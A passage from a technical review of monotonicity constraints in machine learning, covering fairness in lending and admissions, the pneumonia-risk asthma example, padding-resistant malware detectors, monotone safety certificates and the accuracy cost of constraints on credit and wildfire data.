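The two-input model hardly beats chance, so the 28-input rows are more informative. In those rows, the constraints cut the parity gap by about two thirds and the equal-opportunity gap by about a sixth without lowering AUC. But every gap was below one point even without the constraints, so the experiment is weak evidence about lending, where gaps can be far larger.

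### Resentment and the order within groups

Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, reached the same constraint by asking whether anyone could reasonably resent the model. A person has class resentment if the same record would have scored higher in another demographic group, and score resentment if a worse record would have scored higher. A model causes neither if it leaves out the protected attribute, such as race or sex, and is monotone in every input that has an agreed direction.

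Avoiding class resentment conflicts with favouring the less fortunate. If wealth is the protected attribute, Wang and Gupta's rule favours poorer applicants over richer ones with the same record, which is by definition class resentment for the richer applicants. Cole and Williamson's model can't favour a group when records are equal, so it can help a group only through how it weighs the inputs other than the protected attribute.

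Changing those weights without a monotonicity constraint can backfire. In their simulation, college applicants have a single test score that predicts success, and the majority's scores are more spread out, so most of the top scorers belong to the majority. Admitting by a cut-off gives the majority 2.58 times the minority's odds of acceptance. A penalty for unequal acceptance rates cuts this to 1.13, but the fitted rule then gives everyone with a score between 0.9 and 4.0 a lower chance of acceptance than someone who scored 0.9. Adding a monotonicity constraint removes this drop and gives a ratio of 1.11. The monotone rule admits more applicants with middling scores and makes acceptance less certain for top scorers.

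The same thing happened on real law school data, where women had higher grades and lower LSAT scores than men. With a heavy parity penalty, the unconstrained network would often have given applicants a better chance if they had reported a lower LSAT score. On this data set and two others, on reoffending and German credit, the monotone networks had similar or slightly lower accuracy than the unconstrained ones at the same gap between groups.

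Other group-fairness methods also change the order of individuals. In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) measured how much seven of them changed the ranking on five data sets, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. One method had a correlation of −0.758 on law school data, nearly reversing the ranking. Another had correlations of 0.002 among women and 0.034 among men on census income data, close to a random reshuffle. Methods that only adjust the final decisions, such as by setting a separate cut-off for each group, left individuals' scores unchanged. They prove that reordering people within a group makes sense only if the data are biased within that group. Otherwise separate cut-offs are enough, although these cause class resentment.

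A model can also rank people wrongly within a group when no one has applied a fairness method. Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, show this for scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. Take two groups of equal size and three score bands:

| Share qualified, % | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
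| Group A | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Group B | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Everyone | 15 | 20 | 25 |

An employer who shortlists the top two bands rejects members of group A with a 20 per cent chance of being qualified and accepts other members with a 10 per cent chance. Okati et al. call a score within-group monotone if this never happens within any group. Monotonicity in the model's inputs doesn't ensure this property, because the property concerns how the score relates to actual qualification.

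Merging bands fixes this, but pooling adjacent violators can merge more than necessary. Here it first merges the low and middle bands because of group A, which leaves group B falling from 20 to 10 per cent, so it then has to merge all the bands. Merging the middle and high bands instead gives 20 and 25 per cent for group A and 10 and 20 per cent for group B, and keeps two bands. Okati and colleagues give an algorithm that always keeps as many bands as possible when only neighbouring bands can merge.

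They tested it on US Census data from about 3.2 million people, using employment as a proxy for being qualified. With 15 bands, more than 30 per cent of non-citizens were in a band where their group's employment rate was higher than in some band above, compared with almost none of the people born in the US. Some of these reversals may be noise, since small groups have few people in each band. Repairing them made shortlists only slightly longer.

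### Biased records

If the outcomes in the training data are biased, a model can satisfy every monotonicity constraint and still be unfair. In an example from Goethals and colleagues, equally educated men and women deserve the same pay, but women earn 10 per cent less. Suppose a model scores men at $x/50$ and women at $0.9x/50$, where $x$ is years of education. The score rises with education for both, but if men reach a cut-off with 18 years of education, women need 20.

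Wang and Gupta reply that a constraint can remove some kinds of bias. In their invented hiring data, age discrimination makes the score fall for candidates with long experience, and the constraint flattens that part of the curve. In the other example, a second constraint, that women never score below equally educated men, would close the pay gap. With equal numbers of men and women, the least-squares fit under this constraint gives both groups $0.95x/50$.

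That reply doesn't work if the constrained input is biased. Cole and Williamson describe how police sent to areas with high predicted crime make more arrests there, which raises the prediction further. Residents of a more closely policed neighbourhood collect more arrests for the same behaviour, so requiring risk to rise with prior arrests would preserve that bias.

### Stand-in inputs and unordered inputs

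Leaving out the protected attribute doesn't remove its influence, because other inputs can stand in for it. In the US, for example, zip code is strongly correlated with race. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, studied 20,000 applications to a lender in southern Europe. A logistic regression without sensitive inputs still had a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67, so a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group received favourable decisions at about two thirds of the rate of others. Logistic regression is monotone in each input it receives, so reversals in the direction of an input's effect can't explain the gap. A neural network was more accurate but had a lower ratio, 0.58.

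Wang and Gupta concede that their method is fully effective only if developers identify and constrain all the relevant inputs. Developers can also add a group constraint. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) fixes the sign of each coefficient and separately requires

$$\sum_k\bigl(P_0(k)-P_1(k)\bigr)\log\frac{P_0(k)}{P_1(k)}\ \le\ \epsilon,$$

where $P_0(k)$ and $P_1(k)$ are the shares of two demographic groups in score band $k$. The sum is zero if the groups have the same distribution of scores. For the poorer and richer applicants above, with one band on each side of 0.5, it is 1.66. Alcarva found that group corrections could be cheap. One of them, which reweights the training cases, raised the ratio to 0.85 for 1.1 points of AUC.

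The law limits some of these remedies. *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (2024) explains that a US lender commits disparate treatment if it explicitly considers a prohibited factor such as race, so it can't use race as an input to favour a group. Poverty is not a prohibited factor, which leaves more room for Wang and Gupta's second principle. Regulation B also has a one-sided rule that lets a credit-scoring system use age, provided that it doesn't give an elderly applicant's age a negative value.

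Wang and Gupta acknowledge that their method doesn't apply directly to unordered inputs such as addresses, photographs or voice recordings, and an address can stand in for race. For categories, they suggest turning each one into a yes-or-no input and constraining that, but this doesn't prevent a model from favoring one category over another. Suppose membership of category A adds 1 to a score and membership of category B adds 2. Belonging to A never lowers the score, so the constraint holds. But no one can join A without leaving B, so everyone in A scores below otherwise identical people in B. The developer has to compare the two categories directly.

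*Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) raises the same difficulty for fairness tests in general. Someone on maternity leave must be a woman and employed, so "the same person, but a man" doesn't exist. In the paper's example, a classifier approves people who are male and have attribute $g$, or are female and have $g$. For real people the decision depends only on $g$, but a test that switches "male" off without switching "female" on would report discrimination.

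### Who chooses the direction

Card and Smith report the general objection that deontological theories can't justify the particular constraints they impose. The objection applies to monotonicity constraints, because the algorithm enforces whatever direction the developer enters. Cole and Williamson set the directions for the German credit data by intuition, deciding, for example, that no one should gain by asking to borrow more. Koklev notes that the credit literature offers little guidance on the choice.

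Chen and Zhang go further and would keep some monotonicity constraints even if the data contradicted them. They argue that a recent missed payment should always count more than an old one, because forgiveness is part of moral life and people need a chance to improve. A lender who found that old missed payments predicted default better would then knowingly use a less accurate model, and some borrowers would get worse terms as a result.

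Cole and Williamson suggest polling experts on which of two individuals should get the better outcome, and training the model to match their answers. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) proposes using panels to judge whether a model treats similar people alike, because auditors have biases and stakeholders may not trust any single one. A treatment counts as unfair only if a chosen fraction of the panel objects, and varying that fraction shows how much accuracy is lost at each level of agreement.

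A lender could choose directions in the same way, with both borrowers and credit officers on the panel. The required level of agreement would matter a great deal. In the prostate cancer study, even a simple majority rule left most inputs without an agreed direction.

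## Monotonicity as a safety requirement

People who call monotone models safer can mean different things. A doctor may want sensible predictions for patients unlike those in the training data, a security company may want a detector that attackers can't fool by padding their files, and an engineer may want a proof that a system never enters a dangerous state. A model can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others, so each needs its own argument.

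### Patients unlike those in the data

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, predicted deaths from pneumonia with an additive model that also included terms for ten pairs of inputs. Of the 14,199 adults in their data, 1,542 died. Hospitals would use such a model to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

The model's age curve was flat up to 50, rose fastest between 66 and 90, levelled off, and then dropped above 100. Few patients were 95 or older, and the error bars were wide enough to fit a flat curve, so Caruana and colleagues attributed the drop to mild overfitting. They also suggested that people who reach that age may be unusually robust. If a hospital followed the curve, it might send home a patient of 102 whom it would have admitted at 95. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) removed the drop by making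 the curve monotone.

A hard constraint rules out such drops at every age, because training can only choose among functions that never fall. A soft constraint may miss them. Suppose the training patients are 50 to 90 years old and a model with a penalty on wrong-way slopes learns the risk score

$$s(a)=0.35-0.0004\,(a-92)^2$$

for age $a$. The slope is positive at every age in the data, so the penalty is zero however strong the developer makes it. But the curve turns down at 92, and a patient of 106 gets the same score as one of 78. The developer could also apply the penalty at ages up to 110, which works well for one input. With dozens of inputs, there are too many unusual combinations to cover.

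Enforcing monotonicity can also remove real effects. In the pneumonia model, the pair term for age and cancer gave the youngest cancer patients the highest risk, probably because they had had cancer since childhood. Full monotonicity in age would rule out this effect wherever it makes total risk fall with age. The documentation for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, which fits such models, describes a function that makes one curve monotone by isotonic regression. The function does not change pair terms, so users who need full monotonicity in an input have to drop every pair term that contains it.

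For some inputs, a monotonicity constraint would be unsafe in either direction. For example, both very low and very high heart rates raised predicted risk. For 91 per cent of the patients, the records gave a heart rate of 0, meaning normal or not measured, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Neither the data nor a monotonicity constraint could determine the curve in that range.

### The asthma rule

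In the mid-1990s, researchers compared models for predicting patients' risk of dying from pneumonia. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that learned readable rules from one of the data sets produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment was so effective. A model used to decide who needs a bed could therefore send asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their death rate. The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they rejected them because they couldn't tell what other such patterns the networks had learned.

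A monotonicity constraint would only partly fix this. Suppose 10 per cent of the patients have asthma, and 5 per cent of them die, compared with 11 per cent of the others. If the constraint prevents asthma from lowering predicted risk, the best fit predicts 10.4 per cent for both groups. If 20 per cent of asthmatics would die without intensive care, the constrained model predicts only about half that risk. When the data contradict a constraint, the fit usually ends up at the constraint's limit, which here means that asthma has no effect. Caruana and colleagues could also redraw the asthma term by hand to raise risk, but doctors would have to supply the size of the effect, since the data included few untreated asthmatics.

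Adding intensive care as an input is not a simple solution either. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) identifies the treatment policy as the confounder, which influences both the inputs and the outcome, and warns that including confounders as inputs may not be enough. Here, the treatment comes after the decision the model is meant to inform.

Constraining the neural network's response to asthma would have removed the fault the researchers knew about but could have left others hidden. The additive model, whose curves anyone can inspect, showed lower risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said he believed the network had also learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule-learning program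 had produced no rules about them.

Constraining asthma alone might have made the other faults worse. The data also recorded wheezing and chronic lung disease, which presumably overlap with asthma, so training could have shifted asthma's apparent benefit onto them. InterpretML therefore recommends reshaping curves after training instead of constraining them during it. Caruana advises keeping suspect inputs in the model, letting it "become as biased as it can be", and editing it after looking at the curves.

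Users in regulated industries have a reasonable case for monotonicity constraints. In Garve's GitHub thread *Monotone models*, one of them needed monotonicity in every input, and Caruana agreed that constraining the model during training was the best method in that case. The developers also accept such constraints for physical systems with a known monotone law. For the pneumonia data, I would first fit an unconstrained additive model to find out what the records contain, and add constraints only to the version that doctors use.

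Caruana considers the unedited model good for health insurers, who presumably want to predict deaths under the usual care.

Asthmatics have also died less often in more recent data. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* followed 2,469 patients with severe sepsis. Within 28 days, 21.6 per cent of those with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4 per cent of those without asthma. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* pooled studies of Covid-19 patients in Spain and found 22 per cent lower odds of death with asthma, but almost no difference among patients under 60. Neither result shows why. Asthma or its treatment may protect patients, or asthmatics may receive extra care, and the association would have the same direction in both cases. A constraint that prevents a model from predicting lower risk for asthmatics would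 remove a real effect in the first case and a dangerous one in the second.

### Detectors that padding cannot fool

Attackers often try to evade malware detectors by adding harmless content to a malicious file so that it looks more like ordinary software. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) cites an attack of this kind that cut one detector's success rate from 100 to 33 per cent.

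Their defence uses yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a program opens a certain file, and a detector whose suspicion never falls when an input changes from 0 to 1. Adding content can only turn zeros into ones. If $x$ describes the original file, $x'$ the padded one and an output of 1 means "malicious", then

$$x\le x'\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=1\ \Rightarrow\ f(x')=1 .$$

Monotonicity works as a defense only for inputs that attackers can easily change in one direction but not the other. For example, a digital signature from a trusted company is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so Incer and colleagues set that input to 1 when the signature is missing. They counted a company as trusted only if it had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data, and they checked the list by hand. They dropped inputs that attackers could change freely, keeping all or part of 8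 of the 13 input categories and about 100,000 of the 200,000 inputs.

They trained monotone boosted trees on 500,000 scans from before a given date, tested them on the next 40,000, and repeated this for five dates. They also built a combined detector that raises an alarm if either the monotone model or an ordinary one does. The averages over the five dates, in per cent, were:

| Detector | Malware detected | False alarms | Detected, and padding can't hide it |
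|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all inputs | 74.6 | 0.9 | No guarantee |
| Monotone, reduced inputs | 61.9 | 1.0 | 61.9 |
| Combined | 75.2 | 1.0 | 56.0 |

Incer and colleagues call the loss of about 13 points the cost of security. But the monotone detector also had half as many inputs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from the constraint. The combined detector seems the better choice because it matched the ordinary one on unpadded files and still guaranteed detection of more than half the malware.

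The guarantee covers altered versions of files that the detector already catches, so it doesn't help much against new malware. A monotone model trained on data up to March 2013 detected 57 per cent of malware at first but only 44 per cent by June 2014, while its false alarm rate rose from 1.0 to 4.6 per cent. The ordinary model's detection rate also fell, from 68 to 47 per cent.

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same idea to the log of a running program, where each new line can only raise the probability that the program is malicious. Security software can then raise an alarm early without withdrawing it later. But a harmless program's score can't fall either, so one suspicious line counts against it for as long as it runs.

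Microsoft, which has described its own monotone malware models, points out that an attacker can still evade such a model by removing malicious features. The defence therefore depends on how well developers judge which features are hard to remove. Incer and colleagues also assume that attackers haven't tampered with the training data, and they call their method a first step because real attacks do more than add known features.

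### Two corners instead of a search

If each input can vary between a lowest and a highest value, the possible cases form a box. As the earlier section on explanations showed, a monotone model's outputs at the lowest and highest corners bound its outputs everywhere in the box. This is useful for safety because the bounds are exact, since the model reaches both of them at the corners.

Suppose a hospital requires its model to predict a risk of at least 10 per cent for every patient aged 85 or over who takes 40 or more breaths a minute. If predicted risk never falls as any input rises, the hospital can verify this by checking one prediction, for an 85-year-old who takes 40 breaths a minute and has the lowest value of every other input. For an ordinary neural network, a solver would have to search all such patients' possible inputs for an exception, which can take exponential time.

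Inputs without a fixed direction need a separate check for each value. If the model also uses body temperature in ten bands, the hospital needs ten predictions. The corner patient may be someone who couldn't exist, so the check can fail even though the model is correct for every real patient. If the check passes, the proof still holds.

### Proofs for systems that change over time

In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour use corner checks to prove that a system that changes over time never becomes unsafe. They assume that the system itself is monotone, so a higher current state or input never leads to a lower state at the next step. They also assume that any state above an unsafe one is unsafe too.

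Consider a tank that loses half of its water every minute and gains at most 2 litres. It starts with at most 2 litres, holds 10, and is unsafe at 8 or more. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ of the state with three properties:

- $B\le\gamma$ at every starting state;
- $B\ge\eta$ at every unsafe state;
- if $B\le\delta$ now, then $B\le\delta$ at the next step, where $\gamma\le\delta<\eta$.

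Together these properties mean that the system can never get from a start state to an unsafe state. For the tank, $B$ can be the water level itself, with $\gamma=2$, $\delta=5$ and $\eta=8$. To check the third property, we can divide the levels into ten one-litre boxes and, for each box whose lowest level is 5 or less, simulate one minute from its highest level with the largest inflow. The worst case starts at 6 litres and ends at 5, so six simulated minutes prove that the tank is safe forever. Boxes that are too wide can fail the check even when the system is safe. For example, a single box from 5 to 10 litres would fail because 10 litres becomes 7, which is above 5.

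Alavi et al. prove that a system of this kind is safe exactly when it has a monotone certificate, so it is enough to search for monotone ones. They use a neural network as the certificate and train it on a loss that reaches zero only when all the corner conditions hold, so a loss of zero proves that the system is safe. If training fails, their program divides the boxes further or increases $K$, the number of steps it looks ahead. A larger $K$ can make up for wider boxes.

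Their max-monotone network computes

$$N(x)=\min_j N_j\bigl(g_j(x)\bigr),\qquad g_0(x)=\max_i x_i,\qquad g_j(x)=\max_k\,(W_jx+b_j)_k ,$$

where the weights $W_j$ are non-negative and each $N_j$ is a small monotone network with one input. Every operation preserves the order, so $N$ is monotone. Unlike Sill's min-max network, described earlier, it passes each group's maximum through a rising curve before taking the lowest result, and it adds a branch that uses only the largest input. It can approximate any continuous monotone function on the unit cube whose slopes are bounded.

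These are some of the largest systems they certified, with times averaged over ten runs:

| System | Variables | $K$ | Simulator samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Populations | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 1 minute |
| Oscillators, all connected | 9,000 | 2 | 9,007 | 7 minutes |
| Oscillators on a power-grid layout | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |
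| Ribosome flow (protein production) | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |

Two existing methods handled a population model with two species but failed with three, even after 12 hours. Neither method uses monotonicity, so the comparison mainly shows how much assuming it helps.

In every row, the number of samples is the number of variables plus $3K+1$. As in the paper's theorem, this number grows in proportion to the size of the system, but only while the number of boxes stays fixed. The choice of $K$ accounts for almost all of the traffic samples. A road with just two variables and $K=1$ needed 103,000 boxes.

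The network's design also suits the test problems. In all of them, the system is unsafe if any single variable exceeds a limit, which can be detected from the largest input alone. A network with non-negative weights and a classical min-max network both failed within 12 hours on the traffic and population systems. A limit on a total, such as the number of cars on the whole road, would make the comparison more demanding.

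The method needs a simulator, and the user has to know in advance that the system is monotone, for instance from its physics. A tank that must neither overflow nor run dry doesn't fit, because a state above an unsafe one can be safe. Alavi and his co-authors note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the systems they tested were already monotone.

### Wrong in the right direction

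A model that gives every pneumonia patient a 1 per cent risk of death is monotone in every input, because its predictions never fall. A model whose predictions rise with age and every illness, from 0.1 to 2 per cent, is also monotone. In the pneumonia data, where almost 11 per cent of patients died, the second model would rank patients sensibly, but using it would send nearly all of them home. A malware detector that never raises an alarm is monotone too, and padding a file never changes its output.

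A proof about the tank depends on the simulator being accurate. If the real inflow is 5 litres a minute instead of 2, the tank is still monotone, but its volume can rise from 2 litres to 6 and then to 8 within two minutes.

Confounding can also push a curve in the expected direction. Predicted pneumonia risk jumped at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect changes in insurance and access to care at retirement, and that the second may reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently, although it could also be an artefact. A monotonicity constraint would not remove either jump, because risk increases with age in both.

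## What monotonicity costs in accuracy, and what a wrong constraint does

A monotonicity constraint narrows the set of functions that a training program can choose from. If the true regression function never decreases, it stays in the set, and the constraint only lowers the variance, making the fit less sensitive to chance. If the true function decreases somewhere, the constraint excludes it, and the fit has a bias that more data can't remove.

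The dip in the lender's default rates shows how the two effects combine. Suppose first that borrowers with two and with three late payments have the same true rate. Isotonic regression on the two groups then has a typical error 13 per cent smaller than that of the raw rates, whatever the size of the groups. Now suppose the dip is real, with true rates of 14 and 12 per cent, so the constraint is false. The typical errors, in percentage points, are:

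| Borrowers per group | Raw rates | Rising fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With fewer than about 400 borrowers in each group, even the false constraint improves the estimates, because the random error in the raw rates is larger than the bias the constraint adds. Above 400, the constraint makes the estimates worse, and the error of the constrained estimates never drops below one point.

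### The price on five credit data sets

Koklev measured the cost on credit data by training boosted trees with and without constraints on the same cases. His "price of monotonicity" is the relative loss in a metric, which for the AUC is

$$\text{price}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{free}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{constrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{free}}}\times100\% .$$

For the Brier score, the performance loss from monotonicity is the relative increase in the score. For AUC, a relative loss of 1 per cent lowers a value of 0.80 to 0.792, which is 2.7 per cent of the model's margin over chance (0.5).

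Both versions of each model got the same tuning. For most data sets Koklev tried 625 combinations of four settings, and 256 for the largest. He picked the best by three-fold cross-validation, which trains on two thirds of the training data and scores the model on the rest, three times over. He constrained only numerical inputs whose direction followed from economic reasoning and earlier credit research, and checked the directions against the training data. In the table, the ranges cover XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, and the last column comes from a separate XGBoost experiment with every direction reversed:

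| Data | Training cases | Inputs constrained | AUC price, % | Brier price, % | AUC price, reversed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0 to 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.1 | 9.7 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 21.2 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0 to 2.9 | 12.7 to 13.0 | about 3.7 |
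| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5 to 1.1 | −0.7 to 1.9 | 2.5 |

The constraints barely reduced accuracy on the two largest data sets. The choice of library mattered less than the choice of data. On average, the constraints lowered AUC by 0.6 per cent for CatBoost and 0.9 per cent for the other two libraries. Reversing the directions of the constraints increased XGBoost's average drop in AUC from 0.9 to 8.6 per cent and the average worsening of its Brier score from 3.0 to 11.0 per cent.

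Koklev takes the reversed experiment as support for his directions, but it supports them only as a group, because he reversed them all together. On the Taiwanese data he required predicted risk to rise with the credit limit, though lenders tend to give larger limits to customers they consider safer. He also constrained the numerical code for marital status, which puts "married", "single" and "other" on a rising scale. Six strong constraints on repayment history could easily mask the effect of a couple of wrong ones, and wrong ones would help explain an accuracy loss of about 1 per cent on 21,000 training cases.

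The confidence intervals are too narrow because they leave out the variation that would come from a different training sample. Koklev split each data set once and computed the intervals by resampling the test cases 1,000 times with the trained models held fixed. For German credit, with 700 training cases and 300 test cases, another split might well change the sign of the measured change in accuracy. The results also apply only to constraints whose directions had been checked against the training data, so a lender who has to follow someone else's list of directions may lose more accuracy.

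A small average loss in accuracy can also be concentrated in particular cases. Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025) compared constrained and unconstrained XGBoost models on Lending Club loans in *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*. The constraints pushed predictions towards the average, and predicted risk fell more for borrowers who defaulted than for the others. The researchers conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm people's access to credit. For the lender, though, underestimating the risk of borrowers who later default is the more expensive mistake.

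### Why the Polish bankruptcies cost more

Only 4.7 per cent of the Polish companies went bankrupt. The constraints reduced the AUC by 2 to 3 per cent, but they reduced the area under the precision-recall curve, which concentrates on the rare positive cases, by 14 to 16 per cent. This curve depends only on how a model ranks the companies, so the constrained models must have become worse at picking out those that would fail. That also raises the Brier score, although Koklev interprets the rise as a loss of calibration.

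He suggests that 41 constraints are too restrictive for a data set of this size. This explanation is incomplete, because true constraints are more useful when data are scarce. Many constraints should hurt accuracy only if some are false or the training program handles them badly.

Some of the constraints are probably wrong. One requires risk to rise with the ratio of long-term debt to equity. A company with debt of 50 and equity of 100 has a ratio of 0.5. If losses shrink its equity to 10, the ratio rises to 5, but if equity falls to −10, the ratio becomes −5. The constraint then prevents this input from adding to the predicted risk of the company in the worst position. The list also has a wider problem, because Koklev justified each direction separately, but each constraint applies with the other 63 inputs held fixed. Debt as a share of assets and equity as a share of assets add up to roughly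 one, so a real company can hardly change one without changing the other.

Weak fitting is the other possible explanation. The midpoint rule in XGBoost and LightGBM is stricter than monotonicity requires, as Auguste and colleagues showed. But CatBoost enforces constraints differently and its Brier score worsened by almost the same amount (13.0 per cent), so the midpoint rule is unlikely to be the whole cause. Poor fitting can certainly reduce accuracy a lot. In *Adding monotonicity to learning algorithms may impair their accuracy*, Ben-David, Sterling and Tran (2009) tested classifiers on 15 real data sets and found that those with guaranteed monotonicity had no meaningful advantage over a majority-based classifier, which always predicts the most common class. A constant prediction is monotone, so the best monotone model can't do worse and should usually do much better.

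A simulation could separate the explanations. The analyst would treat the constrained model's probabilities as the truth, draw new outcomes from them and retrain the constrained and unconstrained models. Every constraint is true in the simulated data, so if the constrained model is still less accurate, the training method is the cause. If it is more accurate, the analyst can look for false constraints by dropping them for one group of related ratios at a time and checking on new real data whether the accuracy gap disappears.

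### A ceiling on the cost

In *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, published in August 2026, Boris Kriuk proves a simple limit on the price. A model that ignores late payments gives the same prediction for any number of them, so it never falls as they rise, and it never rises either. It satisfies a monotonicity constraint in both directions. The best constrained model therefore can't be worse than the best model without the constrained inputs:

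$$0\ \le\ R_{\text{constrained}}-R_{\text{free}}\ \le\ R_{\text{without inputs}}-R_{\text{free}},$$

where $R$ is the lowest error that each kind of model can reach. The right-hand side is the "ablation gap", the loss from removing the inputs.

The proof assumes only that the model can ignore an input, as trees and neural networks can, so it holds for any measure of error and for other shapes, such as convex or single-peaked curves. A constraint that is exactly backwards adds as much error as removing the input would. Suppose an input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is always the opposite. An unconstrained model makes no mistakes, but the best rising model is wrong half the time, as is the best model without the input.

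Apart from fitting error, a reversed constraint can't lower accuracy more than removing the constrained inputs would. Koklev's reversed experiment therefore implies that the three constrained inputs in the Lending Club data contributed at least 9.7 per cent of the AUC. This makes the loss of 0.1 per cent with the expected directions informative, because a wrong constraint could have lowered the AUC much more. On the Polish data, XGBoost lost 2.3 per cent with the expected directions and about 3.7 per cent with the opposite ones. Such a small difference suggests that some of the expected directions were wrong, or that the 23 unconstrained ratios could replace much of what the others contributed. Koklev didn't train models without the constrained inputs, which would have shown the maximum loss directly.

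Kriuk tested the bound on 26,681 records of fires in Eurasia, classed in rising severity as controlled burns, uncontrolled burns or wildfires. The models used temperature, humidity, wind, rain and the coordinates of the fire, and he constrained only the four weather inputs. He chose their directions from each training sample, and they matched the textbook ones in 53 of 60 cases. The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare classes as much weight as common ones:

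| Test | Free | Constrained | Without weather | Price | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.832 | 0.784 | 0.703 | 0.047 | 0.129 |
| New map squares, 2° wide | 0.603 | 0.585 | 0.560 | 0.018 | 0.043 |
| New map squares, 10° wide | 0.522 | 0.536 | 0.517 | −0.014 | 0.005 |
| Random split, no coordinates | 0.736 | 0.389 | 0.313 | 0.347 | 0.423 |

The constraints reduced accuracy seven times as much when the model didn't have the coordinates. With the coordinates, the model could use a fire's location in place of much of the weather information. A small loss of accuracy may therefore mean only that other inputs can substitute for the constrained ones.

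In the third row, the constrained model is more accurate than the unconstrained one. The bound rules this out for the best possible models but not for models fitted to limited data. Kriuk uses such reversals to measure noise. Of 318 comparisons whose order the theory fixes, 18 came out the wrong way round (six of them repeats of the same results), by up to 0.022. He treats any smaller difference as unresolved, including those in the second and third rows. The true noise is probably larger, since he used a single random seed throughout.

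He advises training an unconstrained model and a model without the constrained inputs before running any experiment on how much a constraint reduces accuracy. If their scores differ by less than the noise, the experiment can't measure the reduction, whatever the constraint.

Monotonicity constraints may reduce performance only slightly even when the unconstrained model doesn't already follow the expected directions. On the wildfire data, the unconstrained model's predictions moved against the textbook directions in 48 per cent of the checks, about what chance would give, yet enforcing those directions reduced performance by at most 0.055. This limit applies only to cases like those in the test data. In a region with a different climate, the coordinates might be useless and a wrong constraint on the weather much more harmful.

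### Checking a constraint against data

Statisticians have developed formal tests of monotonicity. *Testing convex hypotheses on the mean of a Gaussian vector* compares the averages of neighbouring stretches of data, or the slopes of lines fitted to short intervals, and looks for drops too large to be due to chance. *Central limit theorems for the $L_p$-error of smooth isotonic estimators* (2018) fits a monotone curve and an unconstrained smooth one, and rejects monotonicity if they are too far apart. The test in *Testing monotonicity via local least concave majorants* (2014) keeps its false alarm rate below the chosen level at any sample size. *Nonparametric Bayesian testing for monotonicity* (Scott, Shively and Walker, 2013) starts from a prior probability that the function is monotone and weighs the evidence for and against it.

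Passing such a test is weak support for a constraint, because the tests often miss small violations. *Testing Un-Separated Hypotheses by Estimating a Distance* (2013) makes this point about a mostly falling curve with a small bump, which is hard to detect in small data sets. For the lender's two-point dip, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level needs about 3,500 borrowers in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. With 400 per group, where the false constraint starts to do harm, the chance is about one in five. So over a wide range of sample sizes, the constraint makes the estimates worse and the test usually misses the violation. The lender would also have to test all four steps between neighbouring groups, which raises the requirement to about 5,400 per group.

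*Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models* (2012) extended the tests to several inputs, which it describes as new at the time. Testing is still harder with several inputs, because partial monotonicity must hold at every setting of the other inputs. If we cut each of the nine inputs that Koklev constrained in the Taiwanese data into three bands, there are 19,683 combinations, with about one training case for each.

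Developers therefore usually train an unconstrained model first and look at its curves for individual cases. Koklev recommends this, and advises leaving inputs such as age unconstrained unless the curves support a direction. Developers can then add one constraint at a time and compare accuracy on data that played no part in choosing the direction. But an unconstrained model's curves are noisy where an input matters little. In the wildfire data, rain appeared to raise severity in 6 of 15 training samples, contrary to the textbook relationship, although its effect differed clearly from zero in only 2 of the 15. Such counts also depend on how the analyst computes uncertainty. Temperature had a clear effect in 9 samples when Kriuk used map squares 1° wide, and in 5 when he used squares 2° wide.

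### Keeping a constraint that the data contradict

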